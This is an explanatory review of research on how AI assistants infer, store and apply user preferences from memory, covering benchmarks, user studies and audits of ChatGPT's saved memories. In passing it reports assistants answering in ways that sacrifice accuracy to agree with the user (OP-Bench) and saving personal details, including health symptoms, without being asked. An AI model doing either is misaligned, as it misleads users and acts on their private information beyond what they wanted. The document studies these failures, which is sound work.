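*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework that treats each edit a user makes to a model's draft as evidence of a preference, and the amount of editing as a measure of how badly the model misjudged it. The paper's method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that would explain an edit, and stores the description with the text being written. For a new text, it finds the most similar earlier ones and combines the preferences stored with them. In tests with simulated users who edited summaries and emails, CIPHER's drafts needed less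 editing than those of competing methods. However, CIPHER didn't record where a preference applied, so an edit to a client email would influence any later text that looked similar enough.

Later systems made the scope of corrections explicit. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for AI agents that turns corrections into rules. When a user's message might contain a correction, a language model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant, then decides whether the correction should last and where it applies. It discards instructions that were only for the current task. If it can't determine what a correction means or where it applies, the correction doesn't become an active rule.

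A rule records the behaviour the user wants, along with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and it must be based on the user's own words. If the architect wrote "stop putting disclaimers in client emails, unless it's about costs", TellOnce could store client emails as the scope and costs as the exception. If she wrote "keep these short", TellOnce would have to work out what "these" meant from the conversation, or leave the rule inactive if it couldn't.

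TellOnce sets no minimum number of observations. It relies on the quality of a single one, much as one request containing "always" can be as much evidence of a preference as several ordinary requests. This only helps if the model judges the scope correctly, because even a clear rule can be applied too broadly.

Where it can, TellOnce also writes a test for each rule to check the agent's work before the user sees it. To check that the test keeps the rule's meaning, TellOnce generates examples that follow the rule, examples that break it, and examples to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels these without seeing the intended answers, and the test is used only if the labels match those answers and the test gives the right result on every example. The examples to which the rule doesn't apply guard directly against applying it too widely. The user's current instructions always take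 precedence over a stored rule.

Zhou and colleagues first ran a smaller experiment that shows why they added the tests. From real sessions with coding agents, they built 19 tasks with 29 points at which a user's earlier correction was relevant. They then gave six models the corrections in different forms and counted how often the models complied.

| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
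| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope and tests | 70.1% |

The models failed to follow the right rule nearly half the time, even when they were given it. Selecting the relevant rules didn't help. Adding scope and tests did, but the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

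In the main experiment, three simulated users corrected agents during practice tasks. The researchers then froze each memory's contents and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. They measured how often the agents violated the users' preferences on tasks from two collections, ClawArena and MemoryArena. PGMem was the strongest rival memory system.

| Tasks | Model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce |
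|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena travel plans | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena travel plans | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena travel plans | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. The difference between 15.6% and 12.6% is too small to mean much, given how much results varied between the simulated users, but most of the other differences are large. These results are good evidence that agents can learn to follow a preference from very few corrections, but weaker evidence that the rules had the right scope, because an agent could apply every rule a little too widely and still have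 a low violation rate.

### What gets lost in a summary

TellOnce stores conditions and exceptions separately, which most memory systems don't. A system that summarises has to leave something out, and conditions are easy to drop because the sentence still reads well without them.

Suppose the architect asks for a short client email from her phone during each of three site visits in March. A fair summary would be "prefers short client emails when working on site". When the memory fills up, a model might shorten that to "prefers short client emails", and later merge it with other notes as "prefers short emails". Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the last would lead the assistant to shorten an email she writes at her desk to explain why the foundations will cost twice the estimate.

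If each rewrite starts from the previous summary rather than the original messages, a condition that drops out can't come back. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping any given condition (an invented figure), about half of the conditions would be gone after 14 rewrites, or two weeks of nightly rewriting.

Losing a condition also distorts how the system interprets later evidence. If the architect writes a long client email at her desk, the email is consistent with a stored preference that includes the words "when working on site". Without those words, the email seems to contradict the preference, so the system may conclude that she has changed her mind and delete a preference that still holds on site. The same missing phrase can therefore cause a system to over-generalise a preference and later lose it.

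The ice cream example from Shaikh and colleagues shows the same loss in a single step. One proposition included "while writing" and the other "during a meeting". The combined version, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", omits both settings. It could be a fair generalisation from the two, but an assistant that reads it can't tell that the evidence came only from working hours. The system keeps each proposition's link to its observations, so it can check them in a later revision.

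*BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping memory that summarises behaviour into patterns, patterns into themes, and themes into characteristics of the user. Each stage uses only the previous stage's output, so if a pattern leaves out that someone buys running shoes only in January, the later stages cannot recover that detail. To limit this loss, the memory also keeps a factual record alongside its conclusions, listing recent activity by item and summarising older activity by category and brand. Each conclusion includes references to the behaviour behind it.

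Their tests give some idea of how much detail summaries lose. The researchers used more than three years of records from 1,194 customers of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Various memory systems processed each customer's past behaviour, and a language model then used the result to pick the product categories the customer would show interest in next. There were three wrong categories for every right one, so guessing would find 25% of the right ones. The researchers tested familiar areas of shopping separately from those new or nearly new to the customer.

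| What the model could read | Right categories found, familiar areas | Right categories found, new or nearly new areas |
|---|---|---|
| Recent raw records | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| BehaviorMem | 65.0% | 48.3% |
| LightMem, which stores compact entries | 64.6% | 47.6% |
| Mem0, which stores extracted facts | 44.4% | 42.1% |

These figures come from the stronger of the two models that Wang and colleagues used as readers. In familiar areas, both readers did better with the raw records than with any memory built from them. In areas the customer had never visited, BehaviorMem did slightly better than the records, finding 44.7% of the right categories against 41.9%. A general statement such as "is furnishing a first home" may help a model guess what a customer will need next, even though it is a worse record of what she has bought.

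The experiment measured product categories, so it doesn't show how often a summary drops a phrase like "when working on site". It suggests that a memory needs general statements for new cases and the original records for familiar ones. Keeping only the statements saves storage and helps privacy, since a record of every purchase is more sensitive than a line about someone's taste in shoes. But once a system has deleted the observations, it can no longer check whether the architect was on a building site when she asked for a short email.

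## How well do language models judge the reach of a preference?

Language models apply remembered preferences far too readily. In one of the most demanding recent tests, the best of eight models wrote suitable answers to both questions in a pair only 18% of the time. Models often do much better when asked only whether a preference applies, so at least part of the problem arises when they also have to write the answer.

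### Teaching a model where feedback stops

In 2024, Stephan and colleagues collected 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in some situations. They wrote half, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. One piece told the model to answer specific Python questions with code alone. The model should follow it when someone asks for a queue class in Python, but not when someone asks when the Haitian revolution began. Other prompts are harder because they look relevant but aren't. For example, code wouldn't answer a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

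The simplest way to give a model feedback is to put it in the prompt and ask the model to apply it where relevant. The team's own method, C3PO, trains the model instead:

1. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies and lookalike prompts to which it doesn't. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection.
2. The model answers all of them as it normally would.
3. Where the feedback applies, the model revises its answer to follow it.
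4. Training teaches the model to favour the revised answers over the originals where the feedback applies, and to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

Training minimises a total of three losses:

total loss = loss where the feedback applies + λ₁ × loss on unrelated prompts + λ₂ × loss on lookalike prompts

The first loss falls as the model follows the feedback, and the other two rise as it departs from its old answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

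The researchers scored each new answer against the model's original one. A score of 1 in the first column below would mean that the model followed the feedback much better than before. The second column shows how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback was irrelevant, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
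| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training only on prompts where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper's summary gives the 30% reduction in over-generalisation mentioned earlier, but these averages show a larger one, from 0.50 to 0.15. The trained model also followed the feedback somewhat less well where it did apply. Most of the reduction came from including examples of where not to apply the feedback. Without them, training changed unrelated answers as much as the prompt did.

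C3PO used 1,920 such examples for each piece of feedback, including some kept back for testing, even when the feedback was a simple remark about emojis. But the researchers found that they could train a model on two pieces of feedback separately and add the results with almost no loss. They tested this on ten pairs, using Mistral 7B, a small model of the time.

### Working out a preference from earlier sessions

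Stephan's team gave the model its feedback in words, whereas Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, made models infer the preference. In their example, a researcher wants her paper to stress classical methods when she is writing with Dr Chen, who has objected to computational ones, and computational methods when she is writing with Dr Park, who favours them. She never states this rule, so the chatbot has to infer it from only her comments on its drafts.

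The benchmark contains 756 such histories, each with eight past sessions and a new request. In every session, a simulated user names the context, such as a colleague or a tool, then hints at what is wrong with the replies until one satisfies her. The tested model reads the history and infers the preference that applies to the new request. GPT-4o then splits the true and inferred preferences into separate points and compares them.

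Precision is the share of the inferred points that are right, and recall is the share of the true points that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the true preference has three points and a model lists four, two of which are right. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 score is 57%. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by listing everything the user might want.

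Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the ten models, at 55.8%, with a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. No other model passed 50%. These were leading models in early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

The kinds of error are more informative than the ranking. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 poor answers from each of two models.

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
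| Took a preference from the wrong context | 86% | 40% |
| Guessed from the request or from common sense | 10% | 50% |
| Found the right preference but stated it too vaguely | 2% | 6% |
| Invented a preference | 2% | 4% |

DeepSeek-R1's usual mistake was to over-generalise a preference's scope, which would mean, for example, putting Dr Park's methods into Dr Chen's paper. It did this even though the user had named the context at the start of every session. When the researchers removed the sessions from other contexts, scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 76.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in choosing which evidence to use. Models also scored better when the relevant sessions came last, which suggests that they gave recent sessions extra weight regardless of relevance.

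Summarising the sessions first helped weak models and slightly hurt the models built for step-by-step reasoning. Most of the gain was in recall. The summaries helped models extract preferences from the history but not pick the right one.

*CUPID* doesn't test whether a model can recognize when it has too little evidence, because every history contains at least one session, and usually more, with the preference the model needs. In a third of the histories, the simulated user used to have the opposite preference in the same context, but her feedback always reflects a preference she held in that context at the time. She is never in a hurry and never makes a one-off request. A model that replied "there isn't enough evidence yet" would always be wrong, so the benchmark can't reward the caution that the cook's single question about an egg calls for.

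### Jokes in a letter to the tax office

Other tests give the model a written preference and check whether it uses it in the right place. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the memories of ten invented users. Each memory had about 150 entries, five of which were writing preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote to 39 formal recipients, including loan officers and tax officials. A letter to a tax official can follow a preference for bold type but not one for jokes. One model wrote that its user's rental history "probably looks about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention" in a message to a tenant-screening company.

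The researchers measured how often each model used preferences that suited the letter and how often it used preferences that didn't.

| Model | Used suitable preferences | Used unsuitable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% |

Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences. Mistral 7B used the fewest unsuitable preferences, but only because it used few preferences of any kind. All ten models could list the five preferences perfectly when asked, so memory wasn't the problem. Turning on explicit reasoning made two models use more preferences of both kinds.

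Adding an instruction to include only suitable preferences removed most of the error in two of the four models tested. Gemini 3 Pro's use of unsuitable preferences fell from 86% to 13%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 53% to 14%, while each model's use of suitable preferences fell by less than four percentage points. Yoon and colleagues stress that the instruction didn't eliminate the problem, and GPT-5.2 still used 22% of the unsuitable preferences.

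These cases are easy, however, because three of the authors labelled every preference independently and discarded any they disagreed on. A formal recipient is also an obvious clue, and most everyday requests don't contain such a clear clue.

### One request in two situations

In *PairPref*, Lu and colleagues removed that clue. In each of their 1,227 pairs, the preference and request are worded identically and only the circumstances change, so the preference suits one situation but not the other. Models took the test twice, once choosing from four ready-made replies and once writing their own.

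| Model | Right in both situations, choosing | Right in both situations, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% |

Choosing at random would succeed in 12.5% of pairs. When the researchers removed the situation from the prompt, the five models they retested no longer distinguished between the two cases, so the models' choices had depended on the situation.

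The columns aren't directly comparable, because a written answer also had to meet the practical demands of the situation. The researchers also excluded pairs in which a written answer offered both options without committing to either, although a user might find such an answer useful. Even so, Claude Opus 5 was the best at recognising a suitable pair of replies and among the worst at writing one.

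A stricter prompt, which told models that a preference can be true without applying, helped less here than with formal letters. GPT-6 Astra's success in writing rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. Shortening the list of memories from 16 to five did not consistently change the models' choices.

The researchers also tried filtering memories by relevance. A classifier that saw the preference and the request, but not the situation, approved the preference for both situations in 99.4% of pairs. This is expected, since the preference and the request were the same in both. So a memory system that retrieves preferences by topic can't prevent this kind of over-application, however good its search is.

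### Deciding first and writing afterwards

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) investigated why models misuse preferences that they can judge correctly. They divided the task into knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to apply it, and writing an answer that follows the decision. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, on data from the benchmarks *BenchPreS* and RPEval.

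Gemma 4 31B shows the problem most clearly. When the researchers asked it only which preferences suited a formal letter, it rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When they asked it to write the letter, it used those preferences so freely that a judge model scored the leakage at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Jang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it usually classified correctly whether a preference applied, even when a model was about to write. This shows that the information was still present, though not that the model used it.

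Each model then had to state its decisions and write the answer in a single reply. For the letters, Ministral 3 8B had rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but it now rejected 19%, and its letters tended to follow these worse decisions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model carried out a wrong decision more often than it failed to carry out a right one.

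A model could decide worse because it has become worse at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, or because it has become readier to say "apply" to everything. To separate these explanations, the researchers calculated a score for each decision:

decision score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

Each score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of applying the preference. The researchers compared scores with and without an instruction to write a personalised answer afterwards. As a control, they replaced that instruction with one to write "Task completed."

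The instruction to write an answer raised the average score in all 12 combinations, even before the model had written any of the answer. The control instruction had little effect or lowered the score. The instruction to write an answer multiplied the typical odds of "apply" by between about 1.3 and 175. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones almost as well as before, but the higher scores would let more preferences pass a fixed cutoff.

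If a model has a constant bias, a designer can subtract it. When the researchers lowered Ministral 3 8B's scores by the average shift, its correct rejections in the letters rose from 15% to 71% on data not used to estimate that shift. Commercial assistants seldom give outside developers enough access to adjust scores this way, but developers can split the task into two calls without that access. The first call decides which preferences apply, and the second writes the answer with those decisions in its prompt. With two calls, Gemma's leakage in the letters fell from 9.4 to 1.1, while its use of suitable preferences stayed the same.

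The gain was smaller when the model had to find the preference in an old dialogue, where Gemma's leakage fell only from 6.8 to 4.9. The models were also fairly small, at 31 billion parameters or fewer. The study reuses data from two other benchmarks, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. The gap between choosing and writing in *PairPref* suggests that larger models have the same weakness, but Lu's team didn't design their test to isolate it.

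### When the decision alone is wrong

Asking a model to decide separately whether a preference applies won't help if it gets that decision wrong too. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), who created RPEval, asked models to sort preferences into those to ignore, those that should support a more general answer, and those that should dominate the answer. People correctly identified 86% of the preferences that should be ignored, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

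These results look very different from those of Jang's team, whose four models correctly rejected 74% to 81% of the unsuitable stated preferences from the same benchmark. Jang's team used newer models, translated the data from Chinese, and merged "support" and "dominate" into a single "apply" option, which removed the safe-looking middle choice. The wording of the question may therefore matter nearly as much as the choice of model, and designers should test it before relying on a separate decision step.

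GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of the four models tested was the worst. Results from only these four models don't establish Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at this.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as evidence. Suppose a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to help her sleep. If she had wanted a strong beat at bedtime, she would probably have said so. The method compares possible intentions with a form of Bayes' rule:

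probability of an intention, given the request and memory ∝ probability of the request, given that intention and memory × probability of the intention, given memory

A language model can't directly supply the first probability on the right, so it generates the request the user would have written under each intention and ranks the intentions by how close that request is to what she wrote. It separately ranks the intentions by how plausible they are for this user. The method adds the two rankings and chooses the intention with the best total.

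On written answers to RPEval questions with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly 24% of the time, compared with 7% for the best simple prompt shown alongside it. On failures from a large commercial assistant, it got everything right in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for a model with no special instructions and 13% for a prompt that only reminded the model to judge each memory's relevance. Similar instructions worked well for the formal letters, so their effect varies from one setting to another.

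### What a full memory system adds to the problem

Most of these tests give the model a few chosen preferences, but a deployed assistant has to search its memory first. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests that whole process with 1,700 questions about 20 users. It checks for needless personal references, answers that sacrifice accuracy to agree with the user, and answers that keep returning to the same few memories.

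Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61% relative to the same model without one. Some decline was inevitable because a model without memories has little to overuse, so comparing memory systems with each other is more useful. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 for avoiding needless personalisation when it used simple retrieval, but 38 with MemU, which summarises memories into a description of the user.

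Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems rarely returned an empty list. Even for unrelated questions, they fetched loosely similar entries. After adjusting for length, the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question. Filtering or compressing the memories afterwards brought limited improvement and often made useful personalisation worse. A system that can return an empty list would avoid some of these errors without relying on the model to judge whether a memory is relevant.

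### Preferences that don't travel far enough

The main evidence of under-generalisation comes from *Towards Natural Personalization*, published in March 2026. Each of its 100 simulated users expresses ten preferences during a long history and has three unstated ones that follow from the same reasons. Someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products might also want natural cleaning supplies. Models seldom made this kind of inference without a reminder.

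The benchmark also varies how users express their preferences, from a direct statement to complaints and comments scattered over several sessions. Models did worse as the hints became less direct and as the history grew, up to about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They may therefore have failed to extend some preferences because they didn't notice them. This can't explain all the failures, because the GPT-5 models still scored lower on the new scenarios than on the original ones when reminded.

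Models both overuse preferences and fail to extend them, in tests that present preferences very differently. In *BenchPreS* and *PairPref*, the preference is in a short memory entry that the model reads along with the request. In the March study, a remark about shampoo may come tens of thousands of words before a question about floor cleaner. Both errors could plausibly occur because models respond mainly to how prominent a preference is and how closely it matches the topic, and too little to the reason behind it. If so, the architect's assistant would shorten an email about doubled foundation costs because "short emails" is in its notes, but send a long message to a builder on site, who will also read it on his phone.

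If this explanation is right, a stronger reminder to use preferences would reduce one error and increase the other. Storing the reason with the preference might reduce both, but none of these studies tested that.

The size of the under-generalisation problem also depends on whether the users would want the extended preferences. GPT-4.1 generated the users and determined which further preferences followed from the ones they had expressed. A real person who buys eco-friendly shampoo may not care what is in her floor cleaner, and a model would then be right not to extend the preference.

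### Nobody asked the user

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. In nearly all of them, the users are invented, and someone other than the user decided what the user would want.

| Test | What the model receives | Who set the right answer | Who graded the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO experiments | One sentence of feedback | The authors and GPT-4 | GPT-4, or simple rules for 14 pieces of feedback |
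| CUPID | Eight earlier sessions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human checks | GPT-4o |
| BenchPreS | Five stated preferences among about 150 memory entries | Three of the authors | DeepSeek-R1 |
| PairPref | One relevant preference among 16 memories | GPT-5.5, checked by DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash, for written answers |
| RPEval | Stated preferences, or dialogues that imply them | GPT-4.1, with human checks | GPT-4.1, for written answers |
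| OP-Bench | Memories from long conversations | A language model, with human review | A language model, plus a similarity measure for repetition |
| *Towards Natural Personalization* | A long history | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4, for written answers |

Model judges are probably accurate enough to detect large differences. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people on 89% of 300 answers when it judged whether a letter used a preference, so its mistakes can't explain an 86% rate of unsuitable use, but they could explain a gap of two or three points between models.

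The choice of which answers to count as correct is harder to defend. Lu's team counted Claude Opus 5's advice to skip the coffee urn as an error, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might have agreed with it. Two annotators made almost identical judgements on a sample of 200 revised pairs, but they could both be wrong about the taste of someone they don't know. Real users' ratings of personalised answers are a separate body of evidence.

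Only some of these tests measure inference. *CUPID* does so directly, and *Towards Natural Personalization* does when users only hint at what they like. Jang's team used a version of RPEval in which the model must infer the preference from a dialogue. OP-Bench takes its memories from conversations but scores only how the model uses them. *BenchPreS*, *PairPref* and the C3PO experiments give the model the preference in words, so they measure over-application and can't show whether the model would have inferred too much from one request.

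None of the eight studies both varies the number of observations and checks the inferred preference against the user's own judgement. *CUPID* comes closest because it could easily be adapted to give a model one, two or five relevant sessions, but it varies only where those sessions appear in the history. A test of an evidence threshold would also need histories in which the user acted a certain way only because they were in a hurry, and real users who could say whether the model had inferred their preferences correctly.

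## When do users disagree with what was inferred about them?

Users sometimes object to an inference because it is wrong, and sometimes because they didn't want the assistant to make it, even though it is right. More observations can correct some wrong inferences, but they won't resolve the second objection. Benchmarks with invented users can't show how often either objection occurs, so the evidence has to come from real people and their own histories.

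### Eighteen people check what a model inferred

Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users and built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that drew inferences from each person's chat history. The tool read up to 100 recent conversations per person and took at most four of the user's messages from each. One language model picked out facts the user had stated, and a stronger one used these to infer interests, habits, goals, relationships and personality traits. The tool produced 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages, about two per message, so many of them probably rested on little evidence.

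Because nobody could judge 400 inferences in a 90-minute session, each participant picked six that stood out, and the tool added six that it had scored as especially sensitive. One participant got only 11, so the total was 215. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 for accuracy, usefulness, comfort and other qualities.

| Participants' verdict | Inferences | Share of all 215 |
|---|---|---|
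| Accurate | 166 | 77.2% |
| Neither accurate nor inaccurate | 15 | 7.0% |
| Inaccurate | 34 | 15.8% |
| Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 | 10.2% |
| Accurate but uncomfortable | 15 | 7.0% |
| Accurate but not useful for the system to know | 23 | 10.7% |

The lower three rows count some of the same inferences again. On average, participants were comfortable with what they saw and more interested than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inaccurate inferences bothered them most. If the paper counts a rating of 1 or 2 as inaccurate, participants were uncomfortable with about two-thirds of the inaccurate ones and only 9% of the accurate ones.

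One participant found that the tool had treated a single request of hers as an ongoing pattern of behaviour. She wanted to be able to reply that it was wrong, adding "I only asked you one time." She also objected that something she had mentioned once became "a large core memory". This is the same complaint as the one about the egg note, but here it comes from the person the inference was about. The paper doesn't break down the 22 inaccurate and uncomfortable inferences by cause, so it's unclear how many began with a single event.

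Participants thought 23 of the accurate inferences (13.9%) weren't worth knowing. In interviews, 12 participants objected to inferences that fell outside what they mainly used ChatGPT for. One used it for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Nine couldn't see how an inference would improve the answers they got, and five thought the subject too sensitive.

The 77.2% covers only the 3% of inferences that participants rated, which they or the tool had chosen for being striking or sensitive, so it isn't the tool's overall accuracy. Duller inferences could be right more often, or participants could have passed over dull mistakes. All 18 participants were in the United States, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences didn't come from ChatGPT's own memory, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT would have drawn or used the same ones. The result is close to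 the 76% that participants accepted in the email test of General User Models, but the Reflective Layer adapts that system, so this isn't independent support.

Participants also rated whether each inference was accurate "about me/my life", which is a different question from whether an assistant should act on it from now on.

### What ChatGPT saved without a request

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined real ChatGPT memories. Eighty users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the study. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in all.

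Users had asked for only 84 of them, or 4%, and ChatGPT created the rest without a request. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same in a larger group of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for typing errors, and still classed over 95% of memories as unrequested. OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

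A memory can be correct even if nobody asked for it, so Dash's team also checked how well the memories matched what users had written. The paper's headline figure is that 84% were "directly grounded" in the user's context. This figure is based on how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, which has two weaknesses. A longer history will contain more of any memory's words by chance, and the overlap was only 47% when the team compared memories with just the message that triggered them. The history also included earlier memories, so a new memory could count as grounded because it repeated an old one that ChatGPT had written.

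A more useful check used GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the history.

| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| The user stated it, or the memory paraphrased or summarised the user | 77% |
| It followed logically from what the user wrote | 14% |
| The history supported it only weakly | 5% |
| The history didn't support it | 4% |

In one weakly supported case, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The user probably does, but could have been making a playlist for a friend. Some of the scores were too low because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

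Both studies arrived at 77% by coincidence. GPT-4o judged whether users had said something, whereas Monteiro's participants judged whether it was true of them. Nobody asked the 80 users whether they agreed with the memories stored about them. A high grounding score also doesn't rule out over-generalisation, since the egg note would probably have passed as a paraphrase.

It is just as uncertain whether the memories describe anything lasting. Roughly 38% of them contained a preference, wish or goal, and Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT tends to save durable information rather than passing states. But GPT-4o classified the memories by their content and did not check how long they stayed true. For example, when a user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels through his diet. This may have been a long-term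 goal or one he held for only a week.

Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT often recorded temporary symptoms as permanent traits. They used a language model to classify the health information, so this finding, too, depends on how one model labeled another's output. Both audits cover memories that ChatGPT wrote before OpenAI's June 2026 redesign, and the newer version may behave differently.

### When accurate memories make an answer worse

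In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, written with and without their own memories. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each participant ran a prompt in ChatGPT that summarised their preferences and collected their recent questions. They could edit the summary, and they added events from the past month.
2. For each question, the researchers' system retrieved nine memories.
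3. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered the question twice, once with the memories and once without.
4. Another model picked out the 15 questions for which the memories had changed the answer most.
5. The participant chose the answer they would rather receive, without a label showing which one used the memories.

The researchers also varied how strongly they told the models to use the memories. After they removed careless or incomplete responses, 821 comparisons remained.

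| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memories gave no clear advantage under the ordinary instruction, and pushing the models to use them more made the answers less popular. The results also depended on the model. Under the ordinary instruction, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them by 59.5% to 30.7%. These percentages cover only questions where memories made a large difference, so they don't measure how much memory helps in everyday use.

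Participants had been able to correct their profiles beforehand, which suggests that false memories weren't the main problem. One participant asked when to work on a presentation they had to finish. The memories said they were most productive around noon, so the model suggested working from 12 to 2. The participant thought the answer without memories was much better. They gave no reason, and their preference may have had nothing to do with memory, because that answer also set out a fuller plan. Across the study, the number of headings and the length of an answer predicted people's choices better than anything about how it used memories.

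The researchers then tested whether automatic evaluators would choose the same answers as the participants. In 291 comparisons where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67.2% of the time, and the reward model Skywork chose it 81.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched the participants' choices in about 58% of cases and Skywork in 53%. Always choosing the answer without memories would have matched them in 55%.

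Skywork's choices depended heavily on whether it could see the memories. Without them in its input, it chose the answer with memories only 19.6% of the time. A developer who trained an assistant with such a model could end up rewarding it for mentioning personal details that users would rather it left out. The judges in the benchmarks mostly had narrower jobs, such as checking whether a letter contained a joke, so they may not share this bias.

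### Five kinds of disagreement

A user who rejects an inference may mean any of several things, and more observations help with only some of them.

| What the user means | Example from Monteiro and colleagues | Would more observations help? |
|---|---|---|
| It is false. | The tool attached the wrong name to a participant. | Yes, unless the system keeps making the same mistake. |
| It was true once but isn't a habit. | The tool turned one request into a pattern. | Yes, if they come from separate occasions. |
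| It is true of someone else. | The tool took a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. | No, and they may make it worse. |
| It is true, but in another context. | Brainstorming for a business course became an interest in acting. | Only if they come from other contexts. |
| It is true, but unwanted. | The tool was right about a participant's planning, but she couldn't see why it would want to know. | No. |

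Waiting for more evidence works best when the inference was true on only one occasion. One request from the cook left a standing preference unlikely, while three on separate occasions made it probable. The participant who asked once would probably have had no complaint if the tool had waited.

Whether more observations correct a false inference depends on what caused the mistake. If a system misreads one sarcastic remark, later remarks will probably contradict it. But if it reads every short story a novelist writes as autobiography, each new story will add to a false picture of her life.

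Someone else's information can build up in the same way. A job applicant might paste in 20 advertisements that all ask for experience of managing people, and an assistant that attributes the text to him will become increasingly confident that he is a manager. Some of Monteiro's participants had the same problem with shared accounts. A correct inference depends on who wrote the words or whom they describe, which the number of observations doesn't show.

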